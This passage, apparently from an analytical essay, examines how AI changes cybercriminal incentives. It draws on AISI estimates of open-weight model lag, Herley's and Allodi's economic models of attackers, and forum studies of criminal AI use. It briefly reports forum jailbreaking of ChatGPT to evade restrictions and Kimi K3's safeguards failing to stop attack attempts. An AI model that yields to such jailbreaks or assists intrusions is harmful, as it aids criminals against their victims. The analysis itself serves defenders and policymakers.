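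Missed cases are harder to rule out, because these numbers exclude requests that nobody recognised as malicious. Evidence from outside Anthropic would help, such as traces of Mythos on a server seized from criminals. So would results from testers who pose as attackers, because if Anthropic misses half of these testers, finding no misuse is weak evidence that none occurred.

### Four to seven months

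Restricting access to a model protects people only until attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones, which only their developers can run or share. It estimated that the open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short cyber tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the practice networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on "The Last Ones".

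A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, and people can remove its safeguards. AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar models without the same safeguards.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If the lag held, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between early August and early November. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, gives early evidence on whether it did. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by the end of that month.

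| Model | Released or announced | Open-weight? | Average steps out of 32 | Finished "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | No | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Yes | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Planned | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3 had thus done once what Mythos Preview had been the first model to do about three months earlier. On average it was still closer to Opus 4.6. It was further behind in writing exploits for flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It achieved full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. AISI had cautioned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.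 In December, Haigh put the lag at four to six months and expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on a practice network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices partly make up for low reliability by making repeated attempts affordable. A model with a 10% success rate has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On a real network, however, failed attempts might alert the defenders before one succeeds.

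A delay of this length helps more if organisations act quickly. Suppose a software company uses a restricted model to find a serious flaw in its product and issues an update after two months. An open-weight model that can find the same flaw appears in the fifth month. A bank that installs the update within days has fixed the flaw well before then. A clinic that takes until the ninth month is exposed for four months, even if nobody misused the restricted model.

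## Why attackers keep to methods that work

Most criminals seem to get less out of AI models than they could. They may lack curiosity, or they may be responding sensibly to what new methods currently cost and earn. A lasting lack of curiosity would support the fourth step of the sceptical argument, that harm nobody planned for will stay a small part of the risk. If criminals are instead responding to costs, the support is weaker, because costs can change within months.

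### A dog's name and a million emails

Many people's online security is poor, yet most of them come to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) explains this by noting that someone who attacks internet users in bulk must make a profit across all the attempts, including the failures. An attacker who knows the name of a person's dog may occasionally get into a bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth, so most of these accounts stay safe even though they are poorly protected.

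In a separate paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley wrote the condition as E{G} − C > 0. E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, and C is the cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into money, both of which are harder than they look. If one person in 10,000 would make a profitable victim and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, he has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

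In bank fraud, the bottleneck is often getting the money out. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules" to receive the stolen money and send it on in a form the bank cannot recall. Each mule is useful only once or twice. A gang that is short of mules therefore gains little from a cleverer way to steal passwords.

*Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010), a set of slides on earlier work by Herley, compares attacks on chosen individuals with a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, the same money would cover an hour of minimum-wage work on each of just 386 targets. Personalising the spam might have raised the response 4.5 times, but it would have paid off only if it added no more than a few thousandths of a cent to the cost of each email.

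A language model falls between these two ways of working. Suppose it can write a personal message for a tenth of a cent. That is still too expensive for the spam campaign, but $2,800 would buy 2.8 million personal messages instead of 386. Even if each message was far less effective than an hour of human effort, the criminal could come out ahead. The criminal would be using an old method at a lower cost, which may be why so much recorded misuse looks like this.

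### The work-averse attacker

An attacker who already has a working exploit must decide when to pay for another. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that he will put it off for as long as

C / (rN) > δ / (λ + δ) × (θ₂ − θ₁)

Here C is the cost of developing the new exploit, N is the number of target machines and r is the revenue from each. The attacker can already break into a share θ₁ of the machines, and the new exploit would raise this to θ₂. Owners repair their machines at rate λ, and the attacker discounts future income at rate δ. The left side is the cost relative to the revenue from all the targets. The right side is the extra share of machines the attacker could break into, reduced to allow for repairs and delay.

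In an invented example, there are a million machines worth $1 each. The old exploit works on 30% of them, and the new one would raise this to 35%. If δ is 0.1 and λ is 0.4, the right side is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the new exploit is worth developing only if it costs less than 1% of $1 million, or $10,000. An attacker who would have to spend $50,000 keeps using the old one.

Either of two changes could lead the same attacker, with no change in character, to develop the new exploit. If a model cut the development cost to $5,000, the exploit would be worth developing at once. If defenders instead made the old exploit useless, and the new one reached 30% of the machines by itself, the limit would rise to 0.2 × 0.30 × $1 million = $60,000, and even the $50,000 exploit would be worth developing.

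Allodi and colleagues tested their model on attacks that the security firm Symantec had detected on more than a million computers over up to three years. They compared successive attacks on similar machines to see how often attackers switched to a new flaw. Mass attackers generally used only one exploit for each version of a program. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), estimated that attackers replace an exploit after about two years. It also found that the arrival of new exploits depended on how often the software changed, not on how long people had known about a flaw, which fits the idea that attackers switch exploits when they have to.

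The one clear exception involved Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used exploits for two similar flaws. The second exploit was essentially the first with its code rearranged and its variables renamed, so it took almost no work to make. This is a single case, but it suggests that the same attackers might exploit more flaws if models made most exploits that easy to write.

The evidence has limits. The researchers drew their data in 2013, long before criminals had language models, and the regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The records contain only attacks that Symantec's products recognised. Allodi and colleagues also concede that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce the same pattern, although they doubt this explanation because many sellers compete in underground markets. Most importantly, the model covers only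 mass attackers. The researchers treat groups that pursue a few valuable targets separately, since those groups have the resources to study a victim and look for a zero-day.

### What criminals tell each other about AI

People on underground forums discuss what they tried and whether it was worthwhile, which gives a view of attackers that developers' reports cannot. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that matched a list of AI-related words. They read 3,203 closely and later read another sample extending to July 2026.

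Experienced programmers on the forums said chatbots saved them time on ordinary code, often for legal jobs or hobbies. Beginners gained much less because they could not tell when the code was wrong, and ready-made scripts were easier to use. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw. AI spread furthest in schemes that already relied on high volume to earn small returns, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. One popular business was using ChatGPT to write e-books.

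Some sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime. The apparent developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it offered little beyond what anyone could get by jailbreaking ChatGPT, that is, using prompts to get past its restrictions. Forum members worked hard on jailbreaks, but from late 2024 they complained that the methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add useful friction even when people can get around them. Safeguards were stopping some people who did search, which is also a reason not to attribute the whole record to weak search.

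In 2026 the forums changed much as the legitimate software industry did. Members widely adopted Claude for general programming, and some used agents for dull administrative work. Many announced a finished project and then complained that they could not make money from it. Hughes and colleagues found no evidence that AI had restructured the hacking side of this economy by mid-2026.

Evidence from Dread, a large forum on the anonymity network Tor, also supports this. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities between February 2018 and January 2026, and sorted the communities into six stages of fraud, from building tools to laundering the proceeds. AI terms appeared in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30% of the total. Of these, 682 were on the hacking board and eight were in the communities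 concerned with attacking banks and laundering money, where the first appeared in May 2024.

Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where members build up knowledge. That seems too strong, since AI terms appeared in only about 1% of the content even on the hacking board. But members may use AI without mentioning it. A fraudster who translates messages with ChatGPT, for example, has little reason to announce it. AI threads on the hacking board attracted no more replies than other threads, which could mean that members were bored with AI or that they took it for granted.

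Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were producing large gains, people would be selling tools and tutorials based on them. That is persuasive for methods that many people can use at once, but less so for a method that works only while it is secret, which its users might keep off the forums. In 2023 one forum member wrote that the few people who succeeded in making money from AI-generated influencers would never want to draw attention to their work. These studies also cover forums that anyone can join, so they tell us little about closed criminal groups and less about states.

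### Aum Shinrikyo and 11 September

Herley's profit condition applies only to people who want money. Terrorists usually want something else, but most terrorist groups have also kept to familiar methods, mainly guns and bombs. These weapons are comparatively cheap and reliable, and a group that loses its members and money on a failed experiment may be unable to try again.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult with wealth, trained scientists and its own chemical plant, was an exception. Its attempts to use biological agents failed, but it made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. A month later, a truck bomb made mostly from fertiliser and fuel killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. The bomb, an old method, killed far more people and took far less research. Aum's attack had more influence on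 planning, because governments now had to prepare for small groups that could make chemical weapons.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 dominated both the harm from terrorism and the planning against it. They killed nearly 3,000 people, more than any other terrorist attack on record and about as many as 1,000 attacks with three deaths each. Hijacking and suicide attacks were both old methods, but the hijackers combined them by flying airliners full of fuel into buildings. Airlines had taught their crews to cooperate with hijackers, because earlier hijackers had usually wanted to land and negotiate. Planning for that kind of hijacking left the crews less prepared for this one.

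The surprise did not last long. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the plane crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Airlines later reinforced their cockpit doors. These two cases are also famous because the attacks succeeded, while groups that spent years on a new weapon and failed are easier to forget. They show that a rare innovation can cause most of the harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often people who misuse AI will produce one.

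### One finder among 10,000

The main objection to relying on attackers' weak search for new methods is that one success can be enough to surprise everyone. Suppose that 10,000 attackers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular new method in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. If better tools raise each attacker's chance tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success exceeds 99.99%. Even then, a survey would find that about 999 in every 1,000 attackers had not found the method.

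The result hardly changes if nearly all the attackers are incapable of a successful search. Suppose ten of the 10,000 have a 1 in 10 chance each and the other 9,990 have none. The probability of at least one success is then about 65%. A researcher who interviewed 300 attackers chosen at random would miss all ten about three times in four. Forum studies can therefore be right about nearly everyone they cover and still be a poor guide to whether anyone will make a discovery. The problem is worse in practice because skilled actors are harder to find.

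This arithmetic assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that we learn nothing about one actor's chances from another's failure. That is doubtful. Allodi and colleagues point out that mass attackers seldom build their own technology and mostly take it from a shared pool. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Lin and colleagues examined 212 services that sold access to jailbroken models and traced them to eight underlying systems. There were therefore far fewer independent innovators than services.

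Suppose the 10,000 actors amount to only 100 separate searches, each still with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The probability of a discovery drops from 63% to about 1%, and a tenfold improvement raises it only to about 10%. These estimates may be too low, since a search that combines the work of a hundred people should do better than one person working alone.

All the searches could also fail for the same reason, if the method is impossible with current technology. Suppose there is a 50% chance of that, and that otherwise each of the 10,000 actors has a 1 in 5,000 chance. The average chance per actor is still 1 in 10,000, but the probability that someone succeeds is now 43%. Better tools cannot raise that probability above 50% until the technology changes.

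AI could make each person better at searching for weaknesses but also make their searches more alike. If thousands of people ask the same model for weaknesses in the same product, many will get similar suggestions, so together they will find fewer different weaknesses than if they had searched independently. A defender can ask the same model and may find the weakness first.

On the other hand, attackers look for different things. If the chance of finding any particular method were only 1%, the chance of finding at least one of 20 unrelated methods would be about 18%. Nobody knows how many attackers are searching, how likely each is to succeed or how far their efforts overlap, so the 63% is not an estimate. But the calculation shows that step 4 does not follow from step 3, because the risk of a new method can remain high even when most attackers search very little.

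### How a discovery spreads

The connections that make attackers less independent also help discoveries spread. Most attackers never need to search for a new method if they can buy, rent or copy one that someone else has found.

Attackers who avoid doing research themselves can still make it profitable for a supplier, because a market spreads the cost among many buyers. Suppose a new exploit costs $200,000 to develop and would earn any one gang $30,000. No gang would develop it for its own use, but a specialist could rent it to 20 gangs for $15,000 each and take in $300,000, and every gang would still keep $15,000. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian market of this kind to study what leads attackers to adopt new technology.

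Methods can also spread without being sold. Within a year, the way of working that Anthropic first reported in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign had spread to every class of actor the company investigated. On Dread, a small group of users is well placed to pass methods along. The 8.8% of accounts that were active in three or more stages of fraud wrote 48.4% of all content, while 71.6% of accounts kept to a single stage. A few thousand such users could carry a hacker's discovery to money launderers, even if most members never read outside their own board.

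A method also tends to become less effective when many attackers copy it. Herley notes that attacks on millions of people are easy to see, so they attract defenders and rival criminals. Forum members constantly complain that a scheme stopped making money once everyone had heard of it. Hughes and colleagues found that developers often give their scripts away once the scripts no longer work well. Newcomers and the researchers who study the forums may therefore see a method mainly after it has become less effective.

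Someone who discovers a new attack method has to choose between selling it quickly and using it quietly. A criminal has good reason to sell if vendors may soon fix the flaw, while a spy has good reason to tell nobody, because every extra user makes detection more likely. The methods that spread fastest should also become known soonest. A method its finder keeps secret may do less total harm, but defenders may go much longer without planning for it.

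### When an old method stops paying

If attackers respond to incentives, they should search harder for new methods when a familiar one stops earning money. The forums contain several modest examples. People who ran spam websites lost visitors after Google began placing AI summaries above its search results. Some used language models to produce far more pages. Others tried to get chatbots to recommend their products, for instance by planting mentions on Reddit. As victims grew warier, some romance scammers turned to fewer, more personal conversations. When technology companies restricted accounts by device, bot operators relied more on racks of real mobile phones.

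Allodi and colleagues write that attackers who target chip-and-PIN cards have few exploits to choose from and replace them quickly, whereas those who attack computers over the web can leave most known flaws unexploited. This suggests that how closely attackers keep to methods that work depends partly on how many easy options remain.

A strong defence against phishing would therefore probably lead some criminals to look for other methods. It would still be worth having, because others would find no affordable replacement and give up. But the defender should expect the next attacks to look less like past ones, so a threat model based only on past attacks would be least accurate just after it had helped to stop them.

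Cheaper search has a similar effect even if defences don't change. If C in Herley's condition fell to zero, every attack with any expected gain would be worth trying, and the traditional rule that defenders must protect against everything would apply again. Allodi and colleagues likewise treat the all-powerful attacker as the special case in which a new exploit costs nothing. AI models are lowering some of these costs. A run in which GPT-6.2 Astra devised its own way through AISI's hardened practice network typically cost $168, although a real attacker would have to pay for failed attempts, buy or steal access to a model, and risk arrest.

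AI has helped less with other parts of an attack. A thief who uses a model to find a flaw in a bank's software still needs mules to move the money. AI is nearly absent from Dread's discussions of bank attacks and laundering, which suggests that it has not yet changed that work much. This limits how much an ordinary thief gains from finding flaws more easily. An extortionist who is paid in cryptocurrency depends less on mules, and a group that wants to steal secrets or destroy data does not need them at all.
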